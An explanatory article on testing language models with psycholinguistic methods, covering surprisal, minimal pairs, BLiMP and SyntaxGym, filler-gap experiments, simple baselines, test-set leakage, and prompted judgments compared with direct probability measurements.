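# Testing language models with the methods of psycholinguistics, and what their failures show

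## Why language models are tested like experimental subjects

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people learn, understand and produce language. A language model is a computer program that, given the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Since about 2016, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have been giving language models experiments that psycholinguists devised for people, including some for infants too young to speak. They want to find out what a model has learned about language from its training text, and some also hope to learn something about children.

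### From probabilities to surprisal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, an algorithm runs a large body of text through the model and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Given any opening text, the trained model outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next.

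Researchers usually convert these probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a word gets in its context:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. A word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0.

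Misra (2022), in *minicons*, a software library for extracting such scores, gives the values for the sentence "the cat sat on the mat" under GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Converted to bits, they look like this:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Rank among possible next tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.0001 | 13.1 | 1,345 |
| sat | 0.0004 | 11.4 | 257 |
| on | 0.26 | 1.9 | 1 |
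| the | 0.47 | 1.1 | 1 |
| mat | 0.004 | 8.0 | 37 |

The first "the" has no score because nothing precedes it. "Cat" is grammatical but has the highest surprisal in the sentence, because thousands of words can follow "the" and each gets a small share of the probability. A word with high surprisal is therefore unlikely, but not necessarily ungrammatical. Adding the surprisals of the other five words gives the surprisal of the whole string after the opening "the", about 35.6 bits.

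### Why experiments on people are indirect

English speakers immediately reject "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", but few could state the rule it breaks, that the verb agrees with the head of the subject ("keys") however many other nouns come between them. Psycholinguists therefore infer what speakers know from their behaviour, such as their judgments, their slips of the tongue and the time they take over each word. Infants provide much less evidence of this kind. An experimenter cannot give instructions to a six-month-old, and has to design a situation in which something the infant does anyway, such as looking or reaching, can show what the infant knows.

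The ability that a test is meant to measure is called the construct, but the score can reflect something else. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a keynote lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes a well-known case. In a 2007 study, infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up in one scene, and a third pushed it down in another. When offered the helper and the hinderer, nearly all the infants reached for the helper. The construct was a preference for helpful behaviour, and the score was a count of reaches. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced up and down at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, infants tended to choose the hinderer instead. The first team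 responded with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference either way.

A second distinction is between competence, the ability a person has, and performance, what the person does on a given test under given conditions. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hid a toy under a cloth while an infant watched. Infants younger than about eight months typically didn't try to retrieve it, and Piaget concluded that for them an object out of sight had stopped existing. But retrieving the toy takes more than knowing that it is there. The infant also has to remember the hiding place, plan to remove the cloth to reach the toy, and control both hands well enough to do it. An infant who knows the toy exists could fail at any of these steps. Later experimenters measured where infants looked instead of asking them to search, and found signs of the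 knowledge at younger ages. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that language models' scores also depend on more than what the models know.

Adults show the gap too. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) cites a figure of 85% for how often people produce the right verb form in sentences of the "keys to the cabinet" type. Nobody takes the other 15% as proof that English speakers have not mastered agreement.

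Finally, every indirect measure needs a linking assumption, a claim about how the measurement relates to the mental state being studied. For example, readers tend to slow down at "took off" in the sentence "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle." The usual explanation is that they had taken "the vet" to be what the dog scratched, and had to revise. Since the experiment records only reading times, this explanation assumes that people read more slowly when a word violates their expectations. For models, *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) uses surprisal in place of reading time. This substitution is also a linking assumption, and it rests on evidence that human reading time rises roughly in proportion to a word's surprisal.

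### How the methods reached language models

*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) traces the use of neural networks to study human language back to Jeff Elman, who introduced a recurrent network in 1990. Such a network reads a sequence word by word and carries information forward from each word to the next. Elman then tested one on a miniature artificial language with relative clauses and found that it learned the language only under very specific training conditions, though later work disputed this conclusion. Futrell and Mahowald quote a 2006 complaint that such simulations typically used small artificial languages and often scaled poorly.

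Research turned to real language with *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). An LSTM is a recurrent network with improved memory and no built-in grammar. The researchers cut each of about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences off before a present-tense verb and tested whether a network could tell if the verb should be singular or plural. A network they trained specifically for this task was wrong in 0.83% of cases.

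That result is weaker evidence of mastery than it appears, because a comparison network that received only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong in just 4.2% of sentences. Most sentences are easy, since the subject usually stands close to its verb, so a good average is little evidence that a network has learned syntax. The researchers therefore concentrated on sentences in which a noun of the opposite number comes between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet". Psycholinguists call such a noun an attractor, because it causes human speakers to make errors too.

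Networks trained only to predict the next word did badly on these. A large model from Google, with about a billion parameters, preferred the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not a sufficient training signal for dependencies of this kind. But Futrell and colleagues report that by 2018 another team had shown that networks could learn the agreement rule from next-word prediction, and Futrell and Mahowald present results in which GPT-2 gives the grammatical verb the higher probability in all but a few cases. The 2016 measurements were sound, but they came from two particular networks and did not justify a conclusion about the whole training method.

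Dupoux (2018), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, turned such tests into a research programme. The programme aims to explain how infants learn a language by building a system that does the same, and it sets three requirements. First, the system must work at full scale instead of on toy problems. Second, it must learn from input like that of a real child. Systems at the time did not. One speech recogniser had trained on more than 10,000 hours of transcribed speech, while Dupoux estimates that a four-year-old has heard between 700 and 4,000 hours, without transcripts. Third, researchers must compare the system with humans on the same psycholinguistic tests. Dupoux proposes to call a human and a machine "cognitively indistinguishable" on a set of tests if their results overlap numerically.

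Dupoux asks that the tests be valid (they measure the construct and nothing else), reliable (the signal stands out from the noise) and administrable to adults, children and computers alike. The last condition is unusual. An adult can say whether a sentence sounds good. For a nine-month-old, the nearest equivalent is a measure of which of two kinds of speech holds the infant's attention longer. For a machine, it might be the probability of the sentence. All three procedures are meant to measure the same construct, and Dupoux warns that none may give away the desired answer or otherwise make the test invalid. Dupoux's list of tasks has only a question mark in the column for machines when the task is to judge whether a remark suits its context.

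Researchers also use machines' errors to predict infants' errors. Programs that search for word boundaries in running speech make systematic mistakes, such as treating "read it" as one word. Dupoux describes a 2013 experiment in which researchers used a simple model to find frequent false words of this sort and played them to eleven-month-olds. The infants listened longer to these than to rare false words and, as the model's errors had predicted, did not distinguish them from real words of the same frequency.

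By design, the benchmark measures only what a learner knows at a given point, not how the learner came to know it, so a system that works nothing like a brain could still count as indistinguishable from a child.

By 2023, chat models could answer questions in plain English, and people were testing their reasoning and their understanding of other minds. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) argued for using methods from developmental psychology. Frank writes that it is unclear what abstractions lie behind the models' behaviour, and that developmental psychologists have long faced the same problem with "another kind of alien intelligence: human children". In a social media thread that April, Frank judged many, perhaps most, of the published evaluations to be deeply flawed. There was also a practical argument for these methods. Users of a commercial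 chat model could not fix its version or its random seed, the number that makes a random process repeatable, so they could not reproduce an output exactly. They were in the position of an experimenter with a "non-human subject".

In another article that year, Frank added that much of the apparent difference between models and children might come from how people test them. Models often get complex reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks with a good deal of support.

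### What the approach has to offer

The main attraction is control. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that being grammatical cannot be the same thing as being statistically likely, and for raw probabilities that is correct. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of "Snails died the old", which is not English and has a surprisal of about 49 bits under GPT-2. "The ancient crustaceans expired" is impeccable and has about 55, because its words are rarer. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that GPT-2 prefers word salad. The remedy is the psycholinguist's ordinary one, a pair of sentences that differ in a single respect. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probabilities of "are" and "is" have the same context behind them, so its plausibility and length cannot explain the difference. (The two verbs are not equally common, which takes a second pair with a singular subject to correct for.)

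The experimenter also has to commit to a prediction. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, write each prediction as an inequality between conditions. If a model has learned that "as" introduces a clause that cannot stand alone, a full stop should have higher surprisal after "As the doctor studied the book" than after the same words without "As". A model could satisfy the inequality for one sentence by luck, so they test each prediction on a set of sentences, typically 20 to 40. A model that assigned probabilities at random would get about half the comparisons right, whereas GPT-2 got 95.7% right on this prediction.

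Researchers can also draw on decades of existing work. For the sentence about the dog and the vet, Futrell and colleagues adapted materials from a study of human readers into 32 sets of sentences and gave them to four networks. All four assigned higher surprisal to "took off" when there was no comma after "scratched" to prevent the misreading. Other versions used "struggled", which takes no object and so should mislead a careful reader less. Only the two networks with large training sets showed a smaller effect in those versions. Researchers disagreed about whether people use that cue while reading, so human studies do not always establish what the right result would be.

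The last advantage is that the method works without looking inside the model. Futrell and colleagues started from the problem that nobody firmly understood what the internal states of these networks represent, which makes the networks hard to interpret and control. Psychologists have never been able to read a subject's grammar off the brain either, and their experiments do not require it. However, the entry on AI model evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers can trace an ability to a model's training data or design only if the model is openly accessible.

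It is still unclear what a model's score on a test made for people means. *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023) asks whether a model that passes a human test for some ability really has the ability, and the bouncing puppet is a reason for doubt. Failure is at least as hard to interpret. A model that fails may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but lack something else the task requires, like the infant in front of the cloth. The test may also measure the construct well in people but poorly in a machine, since its designers had human memory and habits in mind. The errors found in 2016 seemed to show that next-word prediction could never teach certain things, but within two years it was clear that they showed only what particular networks had not learned.

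## Designing test sentences and scoring them by probability

### From a rule to a pair of sentences

A test starts from a claim about what speakers know, such as the rule of subject-verb agreement. The experimenter turns the claim into a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect so that only one is grammatical. Linguists mark the ungrammatical sentence with an asterisk.

- The key is on the table.
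- \*The key are on the table.

The model passes if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key".

A pass on this pair means very little, because a much simpler program, an n-gram model, would pass too. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of short sequences in its training text. It does not represent subjects, but it prefers "is" here because "key is" is a more common sequence than "key are". The experimenter therefore adds an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject: "The key to the cabinets is/are on the table." Because "cabinets are" is more common than "cabinets is", the adjacent words favour "are", although the correct verb is still "is".

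*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs, tests subject-verb agreement both when the subject and verb are adjacent and when a noun of the other number comes between them. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) points out that a 5-gram model, which looks back four words, was only slightly behind the neural networks in the first case but fell far below the 50% that guessing would give in the second. This means that it was systematically making the verb agree with the wrong noun. The neural networks stayed above chance, but the intervening noun lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 22 percentage points and that of Transformer-XL, another 2019 model, by only 5.

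In all of BLiMP's agreement pairs, including the hard case, the subject is the first noun, so a model could pass by making the verb agree with the first noun, without any grasp of sentence structure. A sentence such as "Next to the lamps, the key to the cabinets is missing" would prevent this, because the subject, "key", is singular while the first noun and the one nearest the verb are both plural. Each such fix rules out one more alternative explanation, but an experimenter can never be certain of having found them all.

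A model can also use meaning to choose the right verb form. In "The dogs in the garden bark", it might pick "bark" because dogs bark and gardens don't. Grammatical but nonsensical sentences remove this clue. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) quotes Chomsky's classic example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". A similar agreement test would compare "The colorless ideas near the sofa sleep furiously" with the same sentence ending in "sleeps furiously". Knowledge about ideas or sofas doesn't favour either verb. However, such sentences are unlike most of what the model has read, so a failure may come from their strangeness.

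All of this depends on comparing sentences within a pair. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, measured how much accuracy drops without the pairing. On a Dutch set of minimal pairs, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored the grammatical sentence higher in 86% of pairs. When the researchers compared a random grammatical sentence from the set with a random ungrammatical one, the grammatical sentence scored higher only 63% of the time.

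### Crossing two factors

In the agreement test the context stays the same and the critical word changes. Often it has to be the other way round. Wilcox and colleagues use the sentence "The old man the walls", in which "man" is a verb, and compare it with "The old manned the walls". The measurement is the surprisal of "the walls", which can only come next if the preceding word is a verb. That surprisal has two parts:

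S(the walls | context) ≈ −log₂ P(verb | context) − log₂ P(the walls | verb, context)

The second part depends on the particular words, so it varies a good deal between sets of sentences. Within a set it is nearly constant, because walls are about equally likely to follow "man" and "manned" when both are verbs. Subtracting one surprisal from the other therefore leaves the first part, which measures how probable a verb was under the model.

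One subtraction is not enough when a rule links two things that can each be present or absent. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" is understood as the object of "devoured", and the place where the object would normally stand is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap, and each needs the other. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested this with a two-by-two design, crossing "what" or "that" with a gap or no gap. The sentences below are theirs, but the surprisals, all for "at sunrise", are invented for illustration.

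| | No gap | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "that" | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. **9 bits** | \*I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. **14 bits** |
| "what" | \*I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. **10 bits** | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. **11 bits** |

The score is the interaction between the two factors:

(S(that, gap) − S(what, gap)) − (S(that, no gap) − S(what, no gap))

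= (14 − 11) − (9 − 10) = 3 − (−1) = 4 bits

The first bracket is the amount by which "what" lowers the surprisal of "at sunrise" when there is a gap. The second is the same quantity when there is no gap, and it is negative here because "what" raises the surprisal. A model that had not connected fillers with gaps would have the same value in both brackets, so the interaction would be zero.

The formula removes several confounds:

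- The words "at sunrise" may be rare, but they are equally rare in all four sentences.
- "What" may make everything after it harder to predict. If it added 2 bits to both sentences that contain it, the sum would be (14 − 13) − (9 − 12), which is still 4.
- "Devoured" without an object may be odd whatever came before. If that added 3 bits to both sentences with a gap, the sum would be (17 − 14) − (9 − 10), again 4.

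An effect of one particular combination does not cancel, for instance if "what" and the following words happened to form a common phrase. In their first experiment, Wilcox and colleagues put words such as "my brother said" between the filler and its clause. They also ran a 5-gram model on the same sentences, and its interaction was exactly zero in every position they tested.

Their two LSTMs, from 2016 and 2018, had positive interactions for gaps in subject, object and prepositional positions. Adding up to twelve words between filler and gap made little consistent difference. A second gap in the same clause, which English normally forbids, made the interaction significantly smaller. The networks also correctly handled some, but not all, of the "islands", parts of a sentence where a gap is not allowed. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), later work extended these findings to transformers,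 the type of network behind today's language models. Whether the dependency can be learned from text alone is a separate dispute.

*What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) gives about 4 bits as the typical size of the interaction for simple sentences like these, but that total may not show which half of the rule a model has learned. In the invented example, three of the four bits come from the sentences with a gap, so the model would have learned much better that a gap needs a filler than that a filler needs a gap. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) therefore reports the two halves separately.

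*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) argues that some filler-gap tests are unsuitable for models that read from left to right, because none of the strings is ungrammatical yet at the word being measured. For example, "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" can still become grammatical if the next word is "with". Wilcox and colleagues had already noticed this problem and also summed surprisal over the rest of the clause. They claimed only that the networks represent a probabilistic link between fillers and gaps, and did not try to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical.

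### BLiMP and SyntaxGym

Experiments like these covered one or two constructions each, with different materials and measures, so nobody could say how a model did on English grammar in general. Researchers tried to fix this with two collections of test sentences from 2019 and 2020.

BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, grouped into 12 phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a script filled it with words from an annotated vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. A model gets a pair right if it gives the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing yields 50%. To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 English speakers judge five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the label in 96.4% of pairs. Individual speakers agreed with it in 88.6% of their judgments, which is the fairer comparison for a single model.

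| | All pairs | Subject-verb agreement | "Ever" and similar words | Islands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-gram model | 61.2 | 60.3 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
| LSTM | 69.8 | 80.1 | 51.7 | 46.6 |
| Transformer-XL | 69.6 | 76.0 | 55.2 | 48.4 |
| GPT-2 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| Individual people | 88.6 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 84.9 |

The researchers also retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on growing amounts of text. From the trend, they estimated that both would need well over 10²⁰ tokens, more text than exists, to match people on islands and on words like "ever", which normally require a negation or something similar. GPT-2, trained on about 8 billion words, did far better than both on these phenomena, so the estimate cannot apply to all language models.

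Words irrelevant to the grammar being tested can distort a whole-sentence score. If a model assigns "are numerous" a much higher probability than "is numerous" in any context, it will score "The cats are numerous" above "The cats is numerous" even if it doesn't rate "are" as more likely than "is" after "The cats". Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence scoring with scoring only the critical word and got broadly similar averages. With Transformer-XL, though, the words after the verb often made the ungrammatical sentence score higher even when the model had given the correct verb the higher probability.

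SyntaxGym, a website for sharing test suites, follows psycholinguistic practice more closely. Its core is 34 suites assembled by Hu and colleagues, 33 of them from earlier studies. A suite typically has 20 to 30 items, most in four versions, and measures the surprisal of a critical region. One suite uses the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", which misleads readers until "found" because they take "kicked" to be the main verb. A model gets an item right only if three predictions all hold. "Found" must have lower surprisal when "forgotten" replaces "kicked", since "forgotten" cannot be the main verb. It must also have lower surprisal when "who was" comes before "kicked". Finally, adding "who was" must lower its surprisal less with "forgotten" than with "kicked". Random guessing would score only about 25% overall, because such criteria are hard to meet by luck.

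The suites take their predictions from grammatical theory and from experiments on readers, but they have no human accuracy rate comparable to BLiMP's 88.6%. As the designers intended, n-gram models did not score appreciably above chance. Among the neural models of 2020, the largest GPT-2 did best, scoring more than twice as high as the worst, an LSTM. Hu and colleagues also trained four kinds of network on 1 to 42 million words of news text, and the kind of network affected scores more than the amount of text. A GPT-2 trained on 14 million words scored about as well as the original, which was trained on over a hundred times as much text. However, the 14-million-word model used a vocabulary of word pieces taken from the original's training text, and its score dropped sharply without that vocabulary.

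BLiMP's 1,000 pairs per set allow finer comparisons than SyntaxGym's few dozen items, but SyntaxGym controls for more factors. Published SyntaxGym scores are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues count an item as correct only if all its inequalities hold, whereas *GiLT* (2026) reports the share of inequalities that hold, averaged over six groups of suites.

### Where recent models stand

Newer models do not always score higher. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, trained new transformers on about 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news. An ordinary one with 500 million parameters scored 72.3% on BLiMP, well below GPT-2, which was seven years older but trained on ten times as much text. A version that also learned to predict each sentence's syntactic tree scored 82.8%. On SyntaxGym the two were much closer, at 80.9% and 83.4%. The ordinary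 model's low BLiMP score reflects how the researchers trained it and is weak evidence about what transformers can learn.

The best recent comparison of models with people is *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), which tests Romanian. The researchers wrote about ten pairs by hand for each of 50 phenomena, and 260 native speakers judged them, at least 50 for every pair. People chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. Two models trained on Romanian, RoBERT and RoGPT2, scored 92% and 90%, and two larger multilingual models scored 82%. All four models scored between 90% and 95% on another 5,942 pairs, which the researchers produced with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and checked with human annotators. RoBERT got 95.4% right in the group of phenomena that includes islands, which were the hardest part of BLiMP in 2019.

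RoGPT2 is no bigger than the smallest GPT-2, so a model doesn't have to be large to score within a few points of native speakers. Researchers can read probabilities directly from all of these models, which don't include the leading commercial chat models.

### Odd sentences and common words

Templates produce some strange sentences. BLiMP contains "Sam ran around some glaciers", and a related test set has "The lie on the foot is flat". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both members of a pair are equally implausible, so the difference between them still comes from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt this, citing an experiment in which implausible meanings affected people's judgments of form even in a forced choice between two sentences, the same task used to collect BLiMP's human figures. The reply holds only if implausibility affects both members equally, and nobody has shown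 that for each of the 67 sets.

Word frequency also affects a sentence's probability, but this problem is easier to handle. One BLiMP pair is "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "\*Rose wasn't boasting Mark". The sentences differ in a single word, which affects the probability through both its grammar and how common it is. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found that models first learn to predict words from their overall frequency and only later use the preceding word. Frequency is therefore likely to distort results most in models with little training, which researchers tend to compare with children.

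A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(sentence) = (log P(sentence) − sum of log P(each word on its own)) / number of tokens

The subtraction removes the advantage a sentence gets from common words, and the division removes the advantage it gets from being short. Popa and colleagues use both throughout. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) divides by length but doesn't correct for word frequency, and BLiMP's original method does neither. The choice can change the result, so a BLiMP score means little without a stated scoring method.

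### How far simple programs get

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) argued that researchers should test models on expert-built test sets that no model has trained on. Any test set may contain regularities its designers never intended, and a model trained on the set would learn them. BLiMP meets both conditions, but Vázquez Martínez and colleagues asked whether meeting them is enough.

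In a 2022 argument about how children learn language, two researchers wrote that "positive results from model learners are more meaningful than negative results". They reasoned that if a model with no advantage over a child learns some piece of grammar, that piece can be learned without such an advantage, whereas a failure could have many causes. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, responding to this argument, accept its logic but object that it "requires faith in the evaluation", because passing a test doesn't show that a model has learned grammar if a program with no grammar can also pass.

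They took BabyBERTa, a small transformer from 2021 trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. They tested it on BLiMP and on Zorro, a set of 23 types of minimal pair that BabyBERTa's developers had written with a child's vocabulary. For comparison, they trained two 5-gram models on the same speech. One counted sequences of words, and the other counted sequences of word classes such as noun and verb. They also wrote a simple rule by hand for each type of pair. For one type in Zorro, the rule is to choose the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the", and for another, it is to choose the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer".

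| Average accuracy (%) | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, word classes | Hand-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zorro | 78.9 | 63.4 | 57.6 | 94.0 |
| BLiMP | 60.7 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 84.4 |

At least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 types and 23 of BLiMP's 67, but on average BabyBERTa was 10 to 15 points ahead of the better one. The researchers also report that the two 5-gram models together did better than BabyBERTa if a sentence pair counts as correct whenever either model gets it right, though they call this comparison unfair. The result is weak because two models guessing independently at random would average 75% by this standard, and the 5-gram models reached only 68.3% on BLiMP.

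The hand-written rules are the more serious finding. The researchers wrote them after looking at the test sentences, and they don't claim that any model uses such rules. But for 14 of Zorro's 23 types, one of these rules is never wrong. A model could therefore score perfectly on those types either by knowing the grammar or by following a simple rule, such as checking for "the" in a particular position.

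As an alternative, the study recommends 519 sentence types that other linguists had collected from a journal and a textbook. The collection includes eight hand-made sentences for each type and graded ratings from many speakers. One pair is "John tried to win" and "\*John tried himself to win". On 2,391 minimal pairs from this collection, all the neural models were further from human accuracy than on BLiMP. A trigram model, which uses only the previous two words as context, did about as well as BabyBERTa when scored with SLOR. However, it was trained on 100 million words, about twenty times as many as the version of BabyBERTa trained on speech to children.

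The graded ratings also made it possible to test how much judgments depend on structure. If a judgment depends on structure, it should hardly change when other words fill the same structure. Within a set of eight sentences, people's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, while the neural models' scores varied by 0.45 to 0.55. The trigram model came closest to people here, at 0.33, but with SLOR it was the furthest away, at 0.60. Since the crudest model can come first or last depending on the formula, this measure is not a reliable guide to which model is most human-like. Still, the larger variation in the neural models, which included versions of BERT and RoBERTa from 2018 and 2019, suggests that their scores depended more on individual words than people's judgments do.

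The Romanian study used hand-written sentences to compare models trained on the same texts. After training on 10 million words of subtitles from children's videos, a trigram model scored 61%, a GPT-2 73% and a newer design called GPT-BERT 77%. With only 1 million words of speech to children, children's books and film subtitles, the scores were 62%, 65% and 71%. The networks learn something that counting short sequences cannot supply, but with the smaller training set GPT-2 led the trigram model by only three points. Without that comparison, its 65% would give too favorable an impression of how much Romanian grammar it had learned.

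### Test sentences in the training text

BLiMP has been free to download since its release, and companies train language models on text from across the web, so a model may have been trained on its sentences. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained some models on books containing the sentences of a speech recognition test, and trained others without those books. The leaked sentences became more probable, most of all in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Such leaks directly threaten the validity of minimal-pair tests, which score models by the probabilities they assign to sentences.

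The effect on a minimal pair is harder to predict, because the published files contain both the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence. A model that had memorised both might gain nothing. The danger is greater if it has also learned which label goes with which sentence. In a parallel case from machine translation, *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters had an error score of 5.27 when translating from English to Ukrainian. The score fell to 5.02 when only the English test sentences were leaked, and to 3.89 when their translations were leaked too.

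The usual check is to search the training text for overlaps. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a standard version, which flags a test item if it shares a run of 13 words with the training text, then scores the model again without the flagged items. This works for long exam questions, but BLiMP's sentences average fewer than ten tokens, so the search would miss most of them even if the training text contained them word for word.

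New sentences are a better safeguard against test items leaking into the training data. The four pretrained models in the Romanian study all came out before Popa and colleagues published their pairs, so having seen the pairs in training cannot explain how well the models did.

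## Asking a model for judgments or measuring its probabilities

The tests described so far measure a model's probabilities. Researchers can also ask a chat model whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists ask native speakers. The two methods can give opposite results for the same model and sentences, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about which result to believe.

### Questions and direct measurements

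Hu and Levy (2023) systematically compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. In what they call a direct measurement, the researcher reads the model's probabilities without asking it a question, for example by comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". In what they call a metalinguistic prompt, the researcher asks the model a question about language. Here, the prompt would quote the same fragment and ask "What word is most likely to come next?", and the researcher would compare the probabilities of the same two words after the question. A model that carried out this request perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but an actual model may not.

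The study had four tasks, each with one direct version and three differently worded prompts:

| Task | Materials |
| --- | --- |
| Predict the last word of a text | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 openings of news articles from March 2023 |
| Choose between two last words ("The archer released the arrow/interview") | 395 pairs |
| Judge a single sentence | 345 pairs from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP |
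| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs |

Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. For the grammar questions, they compared the probabilities the models assigned to "Yes" and "No", or to "1" and "2", as the answer. They did not use the models' written replies.

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best score. The few exceptions were in the two word-level tasks. For example, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when it received an instruction. Models that scored above chance did better when a prompt showed them both sentences than when it showed them one. Prompted results correlated more weakly with direct ones the less the task resembled next-word prediction.

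The single-sentence task favored direct measurement, because the prompted model had to judge each sentence correctly on its own, while the direct method still compared the two sentences in a pair. In English, direct measurement also did better on the fairer test, which was to choose the better of two sentences. But in a small follow-up in Chinese with one GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, direct measurement got about 60% of these choices right and prompting about 80%, so direct measurement can also underestimate a model. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some Chinese text before the sentence to score it properly.

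Hu and Levy propose that this is where the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that models have no such gap, because extra time and resources would not help them as they help people, so "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy answer that a model's probabilities may contain the relevant information even if the model cannot use it to answer a question. A poor score on a metalinguistic prompt is therefore not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. They tested three prompt wordings without worked examples, and they did not test chat models because OpenAI did not release probabilities for those.

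### Three models and 80 people

The best-known negative result from prompting comes from Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They tested text-davinci-002 (davinci2), text-davinci-003 (davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT on eight phenomena, including agreement with an attractor, the order of adjectives, and words like "ever". For each phenomenon they used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences, 80 in all. They asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, in random order.

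Eighty native speakers of English answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. Ten people worked on each phenomenon and judged its ten sentences ten times each. The researchers excluded another 14 people who failed an attention check.

The people were more accurate than the models and much more consistent. Half of the sentences were grammatical, so a perfect judge would have said "yes" half the time:

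| | Correct answers (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| davinci2 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| davinci3 | 55.6 | 89.1 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 |

No model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences overall. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked people's ability to recognise the limits of their language, and that researchers had no good reason to adopt the models as theories of human language at that stage of the models' development.

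A tendency to say "yes" makes such scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% after every grammatical sentence and 70% after every ungrammatical one. If it always gives its more probable answer, it says "yes" to everything and gets 50% right, the same as random guessing. Yet its probabilities separate the two kinds of sentence perfectly. A weaker form of this may have happened with davinci3. The study's estimates imply that it accepted 95–99% of the grammatical sentences and 81–92% of the ungrammatical ones. It did respond to the difference, but its tendency to say "yes" hid most of this.

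The instability has a similar explanation. When a sentence was repeated, the models changed their previous answer roughly a fifth of the time. Dentella and colleagues expected models to be at least as stable as people, since models don't get tired or distracted. But the researchers used the default settings, under which such models choose their words partly at random. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 88% every time would still change its answer about 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). The models' answers may therefore have changed even though the underlying probabilities stayed the same.

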